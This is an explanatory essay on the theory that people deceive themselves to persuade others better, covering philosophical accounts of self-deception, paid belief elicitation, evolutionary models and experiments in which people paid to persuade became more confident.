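# Self-deception as a strategy for persuading investors, recruits and regulators

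## What self-deception is and how private belief is measured

Self-deception means adopting or keeping a false belief, against the evidence one has, because of a motive. The evolutionary theorist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. If this strategic self-deception hypothesis holds, people who persuade for a living, such as founders raising money, should be unusually prone to believing their own pitch. So should the heads of AI companies, who have to convince investors, recruits and regulators that a powerful technology is safe in their hands. But an incentive to believe something does not make the belief false or insincere. Testing the hypothesis therefore requires a clear definition of self-deception and a way to measure what people privately believe.

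### Four founders and one false sentence

A founder might tell investors that her company's new battery is safe when some of the packs catch fire under fast charging. She could make this false claim in four different states of mind.

The founder may be lying. In that case, she has read her engineers' test report, concluded that the packs are dangerous, and wants the investors to think otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out the traditional definition, on which to lie is to state to another person something one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. The statement need not actually be false. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, though he thinks the comrade is somewhere else. The comrade happens to be there, but the prisoner has still lied. People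 can also try to deceive without lying. A founder who says that no customer has reported a fire, when she has not yet shipped to any customer, is misleading people with a true statement.

Suppose instead that the engineers mixed up two files and gave her a clean report. She believes the battery is safe, and her evidence justifies that belief. She has made an honest error, though her investors end up as badly informed as the liar's.

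Or the founder may be bluffing. She has not opened the report, has no view about fires, and knows what investors like to hear. Frankfurt (2005), in *On Bullshit*, took this indifference to the truth to be the essence of bullshit, which he distinguished from lying. Stokke and Fallis (2025), in *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars*, explore a test for it: would the speaker say the same thing, for the same reason, whether or not she believed it? In their example, a woman who wants to sell a traveller an umbrella tells him that it always rains in Chicago at that time of year. She believes the opposite, so she is lying. She would also have said it to make the sale if she had believed it, so on this test she is indifferent to the truth as well. Awkwardly, the test also counts some sincere people as indifferent. A founder may believe that her battery is safe and yet be ready to say so whatever she believed,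 in which case her investors learn nothing from her saying it.

The fourth founder deceives herself. She has read the damning report, but she badly wants the funding round to close. So she decides that the burnt packs came from a bad batch, orders one retest, stops testing when it goes well, and comes to think the battery is safe. This is motivated reasoning, which means searching for, weighing or remembering evidence in a way that favours a wanted conclusion. She believes what she tells the investors. Frankfurt points out that a liar misrepresents both the facts and her own mind. Trivers's proposal is worth taking seriously because a self-deceiver misrepresents only the facts.

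### Whether the self-deceiver knows the truth

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006), self-deceivers at a minimum seem to acquire and maintain a false belief despite contrary evidence, because of some motivation or emotion, and may behave in ways that suggest some awareness of the truth. Philosophers agree on very little beyond this, and they disagree mainly about how much weight to give that awareness.

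Intentionalists model self-deception on one person deceiving another. A deceiver knows the truth and intends the victim to miss it, so a founder who deceives herself about her battery must in some sense know that it catches fire and intend to hide this from herself. Two paradoxes follow. The static paradox is that she must believe at the same time that the battery is safe and that it is not. The dynamic paradox is that she must know what she is doing to carry out the plan, but a trick does not work on someone who knows it is a trick.

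One intentionalist answer to the paradoxes is that the deception happens over time. An official destroys the records of her own wrongdoing and forges innocent diary entries, expecting to forget that she did so. A year later she reads the diary and believes it. She never holds both beliefs at once. But few everyday cases look like this. A philosopher can keep believing her article is excellent while she reads accurate criticisms of it in the rejection letter, before she has had time to forget anything. Another answer is that the mind is divided. Donald Davidson, for example, placed a boundary between the conflicting attitudes that isolates the belief that drives the deception from the belief it produces. This removes the paradoxes, but the division itself then needs explaining.

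Deflationists explain self-deception without the plan or the hidden knowledge. Alfred Mele, whose account has drawn the most scrutiny, gives conditions that are together enough for self-deception, and the fourth founder can meet all of them. Her belief is false. What she wanted biased how she treated the test data, and that bias led her to the belief in a normal way, not by a freak accident. The data she had favoured the opposite conclusion. Mele later added two conditions in reply to critics. She consciously thinks there is a significant chance that she is wrong, and she mistakes her reasoning for properly directed critical thought.

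An obvious objection is that people want many things to be true and do not end up believing most of them. Mele replies that the effect of a desire depends on how bad the person thinks each possible error would be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Josh, who loves a certain chocolate and would hate to learn that exploited farmers grow the cocoa. As a consumer, Josh sees wrongly giving up the chocolate as the worse mistake, so he demands a great deal of evidence against it. If he worked for a fair-trade organisation, where eating tainted chocolate would ruin his credibility, the same desire would not bias his judgement so easily. Intentionalists answer that self-deception may not follow even when a person weighs the errors as Josh the consumer does. That is fair, but they also cannot explain why an intention to deceive oneself forms in one case and not in another.

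A better objection is that some people act as though they know the truth. Ellen, for example, says she is doing well in biology, but she never looks at her test results and hurries away when her teacher wants to discuss them. Deflationists say that merely suspecting the truth would explain this behaviour, and they may be right. Experimenters can detect when a person's estimate departs from the evidence, but they can rarely show that the person also holds a hidden, contrary belief. The definition at the start of this section therefore follows the deflationists in not requiring hidden knowledge, though it allows for it.

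### Deep, stated and experienced belief

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, think the deflationists give up too much. They begin with an incident one of them witnessed. A doctoral student who had produced nothing in about six years announced over sherry that she would finish her dissertation within the year. When a friend remarked with a smile that she would never finish it, she threw her sherry in his face. The incident raises the questions of why she was not smug if she was merely biased, and how anyone could try to deceive herself and fail if self-deception is only bias.

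Their answer separates three levels of belief. Deep belief drives action, including what a person says, and is largely inaccessible to introspection. Stated belief is what the person says. Experienced belief is what she feels to be true after saying it. When stated belief departs from deep belief, the person has attempted self-deception, and the attempt succeeds to the extent that experienced belief matches what she said. The student may have convinced herself, or she may have felt bound to say that she would finish, as a kind of private ritual, while feeling little conviction.

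The formal model has a person choose whatever action or statement gives the highest total of two quantities:

total utility = outcome utility + λ × diagnostic utility

Outcome utility is what the choice brings in practice. Diagnostic utility is the pleasure or pain of what the choice seems to reveal about the person making it, and λ is the weight she gives to that. Someone who takes her own words at face value treats saying "I will finish" as evidence that she will, and believes it. Someone who sees through herself discounts those words, but she still avoids saying "I will not finish" because she would find that entirely credible. So she keeps making a claim that she barely believes. In *Protesting too much*, McKay, Mijovic-Prelec and Prelec (2011) use this point to criticize Trivers and his co-author William von Hippel, who in their view overlook whether self-deceptive speech is credible.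 A founder who calls her battery safe at every meeting, and snaps at the engineer who mentions fires, could believe her claim or barely believe it.

### Choosing a belief to measure

Private belief here means what a person thinks is likely when no audience will see the answer and accuracy is rewarded. To show that such a belief is too optimistic, an experimenter needs a question with a known answer. Performance on a test works well, but in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) distinguish three ways to be overconfident about it. A student who thinks he got five of ten questions right, but got three, has overestimated his score. A student who thinks she came top of the class, when half the class beat her, has overrated her rank. If a hundred students are each at least 90 per cent sure that they scored below five, but twenty of them scored above five, the group is too certain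 of its estimates, even though those twenty did better than they thought.

People often overestimate their score on a test while underestimating their rank, or the reverse. They know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less, so they rely partly on what they expected beforehand, especially when judging others. If everyone expects to score five on a hard quiz but scores two, a typical student might guess that she scored three and the others scored four. She then overestimates her score and underestimates her rank. On easy quizzes the pattern reverses. This explanation doesn't require a wish to look good, so overconfidence alone doesn't prove self-deception.

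Experimenters create the motive by giving a randomly selected group a persuasion goal, which is a conclusion that its members must get others to accept. They then compare the group's private beliefs with those of people who have no such goal. If the persuaders' beliefs are closer to the position they have to argue, self-persuasion has occurred, whatever the cause of the shift. Self-deception is a narrower term. A lawyer who has read only her client's file may come to believe that the client is right, but whether she has deceived herself depends on what else she knew and why she stopped reading. Researchers dispute how many of the shifts in the laboratory count as self-deception.

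Researchers can report the size of a shift in percentage points or relative to how much people's answers vary. If persuaders put their chance of having done well at 55 per cent on average and the others put theirs at 50, the gap is five percentage points, or a relative increase of 10 per cent. Whether five points is a lot depends on how much answers vary, so researchers divide the gap by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread around their average. The result is called a standardised effect size, or *d*. With a standard deviation of 20 points, *d* is 5/20, or 0.25. If the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen persuader will then give a higher figure than a randomly chosen non-persuader about 57 times in 100, compared with 50 if the groups did not differ. By a common convention, 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

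### Paying for the truth

Confidentiality removes one reason to exaggerate, since there is nobody to impress. Payment adds a reason to be accurate, provided that people do best by reporting the probability they actually believe. A widely used payment rule with this property is the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak (BDM) method, named after Becker, DeGroot and Marschak's 1964 paper. It has a reputation for confusing participants. *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects* (Healy, 2020) presents it simply as a list of choices.

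Suppose Ana has taken a test in a group of four and privately thinks there is a 60 per cent chance she finished in the top two. The experimenter gives her a list of 100 choices. In row 1, she chooses between $20 if she finished in the top two and a 1 per cent chance of $20 from a random draw. In row 2, the draw gives a 2 per cent chance, and so on up to 100 per cent in row 100. Ana names the row at which she would switch from the bet on herself to the draw. A computer then picks one row at random and pays her according to her choice in that row.

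Her best switch point is 60. If she says 80 to seem confident, and the computer picks row 70, she is stuck with a bet that she thinks has a 60 per cent chance when she could have had 70. If she says 40 to seem modest, and the computer picks row 45, she gets a 45 per cent chance in place of 60. Averaged over all hundred rows, and judged by her own belief, her prospects look like this:

| Switch point Ana states | Her chance of winning $20 | Expected payment |
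|---|---|---|
| 40 | 66.1% | $13.22 |
| 60 (her true belief) | 68.2% | $13.64 |
| 65 | 68.1% | $13.62 |
| 80 | 66.3% | $13.26 |
| 100 | 60.4% | $12.08 |

Ana's taste for risk does not matter, because every option pays the same $20 and only the chance of getting it differs. The method requires only that she never prefer a gamble that is worse whichever row comes up.

### What a paid answer leaves out

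One weakness of this method is that the penalties for overstatement are small. In the table, overstating her chances by five points costs Ana two cents, and overstating them by twenty points costs her only 38 cents, so a participant who enjoys thinking well of herself can afford to do it.

Participants also have to understand the payment rule. Burfurd and Wilkening (2025), in *Experimental guidance for eliciting beliefs with the Stochastic Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism*, call one version "theoretically elegant but challenging to implement". Healy reports that in his work with a colleague, people answered truthfully when each choice had its own screen, but not when all the choices shared one. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared such rules with simple unpaid questions online. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary of their study, concludes that the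 rules' theoretical advantages do not always yield better data.

A harder limit, Healy warns, is that the experimenter must be able to observe the event and prove it to the participants before the experiment ends. He knows of no method that strictly rewards truthful answers about events nobody can check, and he imagines that none exists. A bet on Ana's rank can be settled within the hour, but not a bet on a distant disaster, such as whether a battery will burn down a house in the next ten years.

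Finally, paying people for correct answers may not reveal their deep beliefs at all. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec showed 85 Princeton students a hundred Korean characters, which none of them could read, and asked whether each looked more male or more female. Students earned two cents each time they gave the answer that most earlier participants had given. They then went through the same characters in a new order, but had to guess the sex of each character before seeing it and then classify it, with two cents for each correct response. A student who had guessed "male" and then saw a female-looking character could admit the miss or decide that the character looked male after all. Changing the classification could not make the guess more accurate, and it risked the money for classifying correctly.

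Many students still reversed an earlier classification to make it match their guess. Some reversals are random, so the experimenters used as a baseline the trials in which a student abandoned a classification that had matched the guess. In the group where a $40 bonus went to the three students with the most accurate classifications, reversals that matched the guess made up 18.3 per cent of trials, against 11.7 per cent for the baseline. In the other group, the bonus went to the best guessers, which gave students more reason to want their guesses to be right. The figures there were 23.4 and 8.6 per cent, a gap of 14.8 percentage points compared with 6.6 in the first group.

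A deflationist can accept all this, since someone who hopes a character is male may come to see it as male without also holding a contrary belief. On either reading, the students' hopes biased their answers even though they had money at stake and nobody to persuade. A confidential, paid answer is good evidence of what a person sincerely thinks at that moment, but much weaker evidence of what she would think if she had no hopes about the answer.

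## The argument that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others

Trivers argued that a person who believes a falsehood may find it easier to make others believe it. He took up the subject in the 1970s to explain why natural selection had not eliminated self-deception, since an animal that misjudges its own strength, or a rival's, should do worse than one that gets them right. In the Scientific American interview *The Hidden Logic of Deception*, he recalled asking why selection would favour "our wonderful organs of perception" only to distort the information they send to the conscious mind.

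### How the idea developed

The idea first appeared in 1976, in Trivers's foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*. Trivers reasoned that if animals commonly deceive each other, natural selection must favour those that can spot deception. That should in turn favour some self-deception, since a deceiver who is unaware of his own motives cannot give them away. Trivers concluded that it was "very naïve" to expect selection to produce ever more accurate pictures of the world.

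Trivers developed the idea further in *The Elements of a Scientific Theory of Self-Deception* (2000). He described a mind that holds true and false information at once, and tends to keep the true information unconscious and the false information conscious because other people meet the conscious part first. He expected this arrangement to be common when people deny an ongoing deception, carry out small selfish schemes without realising it, exaggerate their merits, hold theories about marriage or society that favour themselves, or give innocent accounts of their motives.

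Robert Trivers's example of an unconscious scheme is his own petty theft. For at least 40 years he had been pocketing pens, matches and lighters without noticing, and he once took a school principal's complete set of keys off the desk between them. If anyone challenged him, he could deny any intent to steal with real surprise. But he also stole the chalk he was lecturing with. And he almost never took anything from an empty office, because there he would notice his hand moving towards the pen and stop. The story fits the theory, though ordinary absent-mindedness would explain much of it.

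As evidence of self-promotion, Trivers cites surveys in which 80 per cent of American high-school seniors rated their leadership as better than average and 94 per cent of professors put themselves in the top half of their profession. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because people can misjudge their rank without any wish to look good, as Moore and Healy's work on quizzes showed.

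Von Hippel and Trivers (2011) present the best-known version of the theory in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, which *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published with commentaries and a reply. They argue that self-deception evolved because it lets people avoid the cues that might reveal a conscious lie. They add that it spares people the mental load of lying and can soften the punishment if others discover the deception. More broadly, they claim that people who think too well of themselves display more confidence than they should, which brings social advantages even when they are not trying to convince anyone of a particular falsehood.

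Neither author requires the self-deceiver to know the truth unconsciously. Kurzban (2012), in a review of Trivers's book *The Folly of Fools*, quotes its definition of self-deception, in which "true information is preferentially excluded from consciousness" and is held unconsciously, "if held at all". The theory therefore covers both a founder who unconsciously remembers a damning test report and one who stopped reading the report before she learned the results.

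Trivers thought there was evidence that people unconsciously know things they deny. In a 1979 experiment by Gur and Sackeim, people listened to recordings and said whether each voice was their own. Some denied their own voice, even though the electrical response of their skin jumped as it does when people hear themselves. People began to deny their own voices after the experimenters made them feel bad about themselves, and to claim other people's voices after the experimenters made them feel better. However, Trivers also cites later work suggesting that familiar voices produce a larger response than strangers' voices. The skin response may therefore show only that a voice is familiar, not that the listener knows, at any level, whose it is. The participants also had no audience to deceive.

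### The argument in five premises

Written out as premises, the argument for the strategic self-deception hypothesis runs as follows.

1. Deceiving others often pays.
2. Lying knowingly takes mental effort and produces cues to lying, such as a strained voice or sweating palms.
3. Audiences watch for these cues, and they punish the liars they catch.
4. A person who believes the falsehood shows none of these cues, has nothing to hide, and gets a milder punishment if the truth comes out.
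5. These gains are sometimes larger than the cost of acting on a false belief.

It follows that selection can favour people who deceive themselves when they have something to gain by deceiving others. Learning could have the same effect within one lifetime if people gradually adopt beliefs that others have responded to well.

Deception can benefit the deceiver without any self-deception. One harmless American snake has the colours of the venomous coral snake, and predators leave it alone. Believing itself venomous would not help the snake, because its colours look the same whatever it believes. The argument therefore depends on a feature peculiar to human liars, whose state of mind can show in how they look and sound. In *Deceit and Self-Deception*, Trivers (2006) imagines lying to his audience about something they care about. They might notice his shifty eyes or the quality of his voice,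 but if he did not know that he was lying, he would show no such signs.

Trivers supports the claim about punishment with evidence from other animals, including sparrows, which suggests that animals often attack a deceiver they have found out. Among people, punishment depends largely on what the deceiver knew, so someone who passes on a false rumour in good faith is usually punished less than the person who made it up. McKay and colleagues open their commentary with a joke that the Victorian prime minister William Gladstone, like every politician, always had a card up his sleeve, but unlike the others believed the Lord had put it there. An opponent who found the card would find it harder to accuse Gladstone of cheating than of being deluded.

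Even if all of this is true, self-deception could still do people more harm than good, because they act on the falsehoods they believe. The conclusion rests on the fifth premise, which concerns how large the benefits of self-deception are relative to its harms.

### When a sincere falsehood beats a lie

A simple formula makes the comparison explicit. Suppose that a speaker will put the same falsehood to the same audience, either as a sincere believer or as a liar. Sincere belief leaves her better off, on average, when

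(p<sub>s</sub> − p<sub>l</sub>)B + qF > C

Here p<sub>s</sub> is her chance of persuading the audience if she believes what she says, p<sub>l</sub> is her chance if she is lying, and B is the value to her of persuading them. If she lies, q is the chance that the audience catches her, and F is how much greater the penalty is for a knowing lie than for an honest mistake. C is the loss she suffers by acting on the false belief.

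Suppose a founder's battery packs catch fire under fast charging, and closing the funding round is worth $1 million to her. Investors would believe her 40 per cent of the time if she sincerely thought the packs were safe and 30 per cent of the time if she were lying, so sincerity is worth 0.1 × $1 million, or $100,000. If she lies, there is also a 10 per cent chance that they catch her, which would cost her $500,000 more than an honest mistake would, so avoiding that risk is worth another $50,000. But a founder who knows about the fires can quietly redesign the packs, whereas one who thinks they are safe will ship them. If shipping them adds an expected loss of $300,000, and she bears all of it, that loss exceeds the $150,000 gain from sincerity, and she does better to lie than to deceive herself.

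Now suppose that customers and insurers bear three-quarters of the loss. Her share is then $75,000, so she is better off sincerely believing, even though the fires do as much damage as before.

| Case | Gain from being more persuasive | Gain from avoiding the penalty for lying | Cost of the false belief to her | Better for her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She bears the whole loss | $100,000 | $50,000 | $300,000 | Lying |
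| Others bear three-quarters of it | $100,000 | $50,000 | $75,000 | Sincere belief |
| Others bear three-quarters, but investors believe liars just as often | $0 | $50,000 | $75,000 | Lying |

With the original figures, sincere belief leaves her better off once others bear more than half the loss. If she made the same pitch to five investors, each with a separate million to offer on the same terms, the gains would total $750,000, but she would still bear the loss from misjudging the battery only once. People who make the same case to many audiences therefore have more to gain from believing it than people who make it once.

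This formula is a simplification. It compares only two ways of convincing people of a falsehood, when telling the investors about the fires might be better than either. It also omits the effort of lying, which would add something to the left-hand side, and treats belief as all or nothing. The hypothesis is that selection or experience has shaped people's minds so that they tend to behave as though they had done this calculation and chosen their beliefs accordingly, although nobody actually does so.

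### Who pays for the false belief

In 1982 Trivers and Huey Newton analysed the crash of Air Florida Flight 90, which took off with snow on its wings. The co-pilot remarked on the snow and on how long it had been since the de-icing. During take-off he pointed out instrument readings that did not make sense, while they could still have stopped safely. The pilot spoke once, to explain the readings away. Trivers suspects that this casual overconfidence had helped the pilot on many minor occasions before it killed him. So a false belief can bring small, frequent benefits and rare but enormous harm, which makes it hard for anyone to learn from experience that the belief is a bad one.

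Unlike the pilot, who shared his passengers' risk, the managers at NASA did not share the astronauts'. Trivers, drawing on the physicist Richard Feynman's account of the 1986 *Challenger* explosion, argues that the agency talked itself into a false view of the space shuttle because it had to sell it to Congress and the public. In the 1960s the country had already agreed to go to the moon, so NASA could design its spacecraft on engineering grounds. Afterwards it was a $5 billion bureaucracy in need of work, and it chose a reusable, crewed vehicle partly because this would attract money.

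The safety unit reasoned badly as a result. Seven of twenty-four flights had come back with damage to the O-rings, the seals on the booster rockets. Plotting all twenty-four flights against temperature would have shown that damage was more common in the cold. But the unit dismissed the seventeen undamaged flights as irrelevant, then ruled out temperature because some of the other seven had taken off in warm weather. When one seal burned a third of the way through, NASA described this as a threefold safety factor. According to Trivers, all twelve engineers at the company that made the seals voted against launching that morning. He observes that the astronauts died, while the upper ranks of NASA may have benefited.

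This case fits the second row of the table, except that lives were at stake instead of dollars. The account is told in hindsight, and Trivers concedes that the evidence linking disasters to self-deception is suggestive but not yet scientific. He also extends the idea from people to organisations, comparing NASA's leaders to the conscious part of a mind and the engineers to the unconscious part, but a manager who has never heard the engineers' objections has deceived himself only if he arranged not to hear them.

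### What happens when someone calls the bluff

Several critics thought that the theory underrated the risk to the deceiver. An animal that exaggerates its strength will frighten off some rivals, but eventually one will fight. If the animal believes its own display, it will stand its ground and get hurt. Ramírez and Marshall attribute this objection to commentaries by Frey and Voland and by Funder, among others. In their reply, von Hippel and Trivers answered that plausibility limits self-deception, since a belief that others can easily disprove is of little use for fooling them. That answer helps less with fights than with vague claims about character or prospects, because a fight tests even a plausible claim.

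Ramírez and Marshall (2015), in *Self-deception can evolve under appropriate costs*, took up the case of fights with what they call the first model designed to investigate Trivers's proposal. Two animals meet over a resource worth r. One of them, the owner, got there first, and the other decides whether to challenge it. If they fight, both pay a cost c, and the stronger one wins and takes the resource. Each animal estimates its chance of winning, p, and fights if the expected payoff is positive:

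p(r − c) + (1 − p)(−c) > 0, which simplifies to p > c/r

If the resource is worth four times what the animal loses by fighting, the animal should fight whenever it thinks its chance of winning is above one in four.

Two inherited biases can distort these estimates. The internal bias, k, is the amount by which an animal overrates its own strength. The external bias, s, is the amount by which it exaggerates its strength to others, as a frog does when it puffs itself up. The rival sees the exaggerated strength, with some random error added. In the model's terms, an animal with a large s and no k is a conscious deceiver, because it shows others more strength than it believes it has. An animal whose k equals its s believes it is as strong as the display suggests.

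Ramírez and Marshall then added Trivers's premise that conscious deception burdens the deceiver. Each animal incurs a penalty proportional to the gap between k and s, and another proportional to s², because displays also take resources. They ran populations of 500 animals for 5,000 generations. In each generation, roughly the best-performing half survived and left copies to replace the rest, and about 1 per cent of the animals mutated.

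When conscious deception carried no penalty, the two biases generally evolved to different values. With a penalty, they converged only when the resource was worth much more than the losses from a fight and the animals were quite uncertain about each other's strength. Conscious deceivers could still compete successfully when the resource was very valuable and the animals could judge each other accurately.

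Convergence alone does not prove much, because an honest animal, with both biases at zero, also avoids the penalty for conscious deception. Differences in the size of the internal bias across simulations are stronger evidence. When the resource was valuable and information was poor, animals that could deceive others generally evolved larger internal biases than animals that could not. The internal biases were also generally larger with the penalty than without it.

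So the risk of a fight need not make self-deception a losing strategy, contrary to the objection. The model assumes that conscious lying carries a penalty and does not show that it does. But its finding that uncertainty is needed is useful, and it agrees with a distinction that Trivers takes from the anthropologist Richard Wrangham's work on war. Raiders who outnumber a few neighbours can see that they do, which leaves little room for self-deception. Generals before a battle between large armies find it much harder to judge their chances, and the history of warfare includes many who expected to win but lost.

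### If people are bad at spotting lies

A different objection concerns the second and third premises. If audiences rarely notice cues to lying, a liar loses little by knowing the truth. In laboratory tests, people who judge whether strangers are lying do only slightly better than chance, even though the liars are lying consciously, on instruction, and should leak cues if anyone does. Commentators on the 2011 article asked why self-deception would have evolved to defeat such poor lie detectors. In the formula, p<sub>s</sub> and p<sub>l</sub> would be almost equal and q would be small, which leaves hardly anything to offset C.

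Von Hippel and Trivers replied that lie-detection experiments are a poor guide to ordinary life. The judges usually watch strangers tell lies of little consequence and cannot ask them questions. People in small communities lie to relatives, friends and rivals, who know them well, care about the answer and can return to the subject later. This criticism is fair, and acquaintances may well catch more lies.

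The reply depends on how acquaintances catch liars. A wife might hear her husband's voice falter, a cue that sincere belief would have removed. But if she finds the hotel receipt instead, his sincerity would not have kept the facts from her. Checking facts exposes a self-deceiver as surely as a liar, and at best his sincerity earns him a milder punishment. The reply therefore succeeds only if acquaintances are good at reading the speaker himself, and a high rate of detection in everyday life would not show that they are.

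### Self-deception without an audience

The remaining objection is that people may deceive themselves for reasons that have nothing to do with fooling anyone else. Trivers accepted this possibility in 2000, when he discussed research on positive illusions, which are mildly inflated views of oneself, one's control over events and one's future. Some psychologists think these illusions are beneficial in their own right. People weigh their options fairly rationally while they are still choosing, but once they have chosen, they come to see their choice as the best available and seem to function better for it.

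Trivers also attributes some self-deception to family relationships. A child who depends on an abusive mother may benefit from believing that the mother is good, but may still hold that belief, and have low self-esteem, as an adult. More speculatively, he suggests that the genes a person inherits from each parent benefit from somewhat different behavior, and that this conflict could distort information in the person's mind.

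The simplest rival explanation is that people deceive themselves for comfort. It is more pleasant to think that one's battery is safe or one's marriage is happy. Scientific American's *Living a Lie* objects that feeling good does not by itself affect survival or reproduction. Selection can favour a comforting falsehood only if the comfort leads people to do something useful. This is a good argument against the claim that self-deception evolved to provide comfort, but it does not rule out that people now deceive themselves for comfort, just as they eat sugar for the taste, regardless of why they evolved to like it.

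A related view is that self-deception protects self-esteem and keeps people from despair. Depressed people tend not to inflate themselves in the usual ways, and some have concluded from this that everyone would be depressed if they saw things as they are. Trivers thinks it more likely that depression is a time for reassessing oneself, when self-inflation would serve no purpose.

Self-deception may instead supply motivation. A founder who knew the true odds might never start a company. Pinker (2011), in *Representations and decision rules in the theory of self-deception*, objects that a false belief is a strange way to produce action. If a venture with a one in five chance of success is worth starting, evolution could have made people willing to act at those odds. They would get all the benefits of boldness and still know the odds when deciding how much of their savings to put in. Pinker concludes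 that self-deception is adaptive only when there is an audience able to detect deception. He thus defends the central claim that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others, though he has strong reservations about how widely the authors apply their theory.

Pinker assumes that evolution can adjust the rule for acting on a belief as easily as the belief itself. Ramírez and Marshall show what happens if it cannot, using a simpler version of their model in which nobody deceives anyone and an owner faces challengers who always fight. If the decision rule is fixed and owners make some error in judging rivals, they usually do best with a biased view of their own strength. When the resource is worth less than twice the cost of a fight, an unbiased owner gives way to some rivals it would have beaten, and overconfidence corrects this. When the resource is worth more than twice the cost, an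 unbiased owner fights some stronger rivals and would do better to underrate itself. A bias can therefore help an individual even when there is no one to deceive, but the helpful bias may be underconfidence.

McKay and colleagues offer another account, the self-signalling model, which involves no outside audience. In the play within *Hamlet*, a queen vows so insistently never to remarry that Hamlet's mother thinks she protests too much. The queen may be a hypocrite who hopes to fool her husband, or she may be trying to convince herself, as the model allows. An onlooker would hear the same speech in either case.

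Von Hippel and Trivers discussed private benefits in their reply and concluded that none of the commentaries called for a major change to the theory. The theory does not strictly require the commentaries to be wrong about these benefits, since a belief can both comfort a person and help her persuade others. But the explanations make different predictions. Overconfident people should become happier or more successful if self-deception is for comfort or motivation, and they should gain socially if it is for its effect on others.

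Von Hippel and two colleagues tested these predictions by following Australian schoolboys over two years, in work that Scientific American reported before its publication in 2018. Boys who were overconfident about their athletic ability tended to become more popular. Boys who were overconfident about their intellectual ability did not, perhaps because their schoolmates cared more about sport. Overconfidence predicted neither better mental health nor better performance. These results favour the social explanation over its rivals, but only for athletic overconfidence, and the boys who overrated themselves may have differed from the others in ways that made them popular anyway. The study also does not show that the prospect of an audience made the boys overconfident, which only an experiment that assigns persuasion goals at random can test.

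## What happens to private beliefs when people are paid to persuade

Three teams of researchers have tested whether people who can earn money by persuading others come to believe their own case. They assigned the persuasion goal at random, so a difference in belief cannot simply reflect who likes to persuade. Students in Munich had to convince interviewers that they had done well on an intelligence test. Online participants had to portray a stranger as likeable or unlikeable, and quiz-takers had to write essays about how well they had scored. In all three studies, the persuaders' beliefs moved towards the position they had to argue. The shift was small where the researchers reported its size. There is stronger evidence that these shifts happened than that they made people more persuasive.

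### An intelligence test and a €15 prize

Schwardmann and van der Weele reported an experiment with 288 participants in *Deception and Self-Deception* (2017; journal version 2019). They spent 15 minutes teaching participants the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak payment rule, and continued only once everyone had correctly answered four questions about it. Participants then had ten minutes to solve 15 Raven matrices, puzzles in which they had to find the missing piece of a pattern. The computer sorted them into anonymous groups of four, and the two best scorers in each group earned €2. Nobody learned their rank until the end of the session.

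After the test, half the participants learned that they were "contestants" and that four employers would soon interview each of them face to face. The computer would pick one of those interviews at random, and a contestant would win €15 if the employer in that interview rated them among the top two in the group. The other half would later play the employers but did not yet know about the interviews. Everyone then privately stated the probability that they had finished in the top two, with a €3 prize at stake under the payment rule.

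Exactly half the participants were in the top two of their group, so accurate beliefs would have averaged 50 per cent. The control group averaged 57.8 per cent and the contestants 62.0, so both were overconfident. The prospect of the interviews explains only about a third of the contestants' overconfidence. The rest also appeared in the control group, which had no persuasion goal, and some of it may come from the imperfect information about other people's scores that Moore and Healy describe.

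The gap of 4.2 percentage points counts as a small effect (*d* = 0.23). If the prize had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 4.9 per cent of the time (P = 0.049), just under the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance.

The result's statistical significance depends on one person. A member of the control group put the chance of a top-two finish at 5 per cent, far below anyone else. Removing this participant narrows the gap only slightly, to about 3.8 points, but the result is then no longer significant. In the 2019 journal version of *Deception and Self-Deception*, the researchers defend keeping the participant, who had in fact not finished in the top two. They add that Trivers would expect such realism to be rarer among people who have something to gain from persuasion. This defence is reasonable, but the study needed repeating because its result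 depended on one of 288 participants.

Schwardmann and van der Weele repeated the experiment with 400 new participants. This time, 100 people learned about the interviews before stating their beliefs and 300 did not. Stated confidence averaged 60.8 per cent in the informed group and 54.4 per cent in the other, a difference that chance would rarely produce (P = 0.006, *d* = 0.32). With both experiments pooled, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap runs from about 3 to 9 percentage points. The prospect of persuading someone therefore seems to raise people's stated confidence, though not by much.

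### Whether the contestants believed their own figures

The payment rule gave contestants, like Ana, only a weak reason to report their true beliefs. With a €3 prize, someone who privately thought 58 per cent and reported 62 would lose about a quarter of a cent on average. A contestant who already planned to exaggerate in the interviews might have accepted that loss to avoid looking like a liar to the experimenters, who would see both figures.

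The follow-up experiment checked whether a wish to look consistent explained the main result. After the interviews, the researchers asked contestants for their beliefs again, this time without paying for accuracy, so contestants lost no money by being consistent. Of the 200 contestants, 48 repeated exactly the figure they had given their last employer. If a wish to look consistent explained the main result, the prospect of the interviews should have raised these people's earlier, paid answers more than other people's. Schwardmann and van der Weele found no sign of that. However, the standard error of their estimate was about 7 points, larger than the whole effect they were trying to explain, so the check could easily have missed a real difference.

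The researchers also looked for the motive behind the shift. Participants read about contestants from the first experiment and guessed how likely each was to be chosen. Two of these contestants had finished in the top two and told the employer they were 75 per cent confident, but one privately believed 75 per cent and the other 35. Participants who thought private confidence would make a large difference also responded more to the prospect of being interviewed, as one would expect if they became confident in order to persuade. However, the pattern fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and participants made these guesses only after their own interviews. The working paper called the results "direct evidence" of a persuasion motive, while the journal version more fairly calls them "suggestive".

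The researchers tested two other motives. People who dislike lying might inflate their beliefs to have less to lie about. Wishful thinkers who expect employers to recognise ability might inflate theirs because expecting €15 is pleasant. The researchers found support for neither motive, but these estimates were also imprecise, so both may still have played some part.

Schwardmann and van der Weele had predicted that assertive people, who presumably care more about impressing others, would respond most to the interviews. But assertive people, though more confident to begin with, responded less. For someone at the bottom of the assertiveness scale, confidence rose by an estimated 12.5 points. The researchers suggest that assertive people are confident in any situation, while other people adjust their confidence to what the situation rewards.

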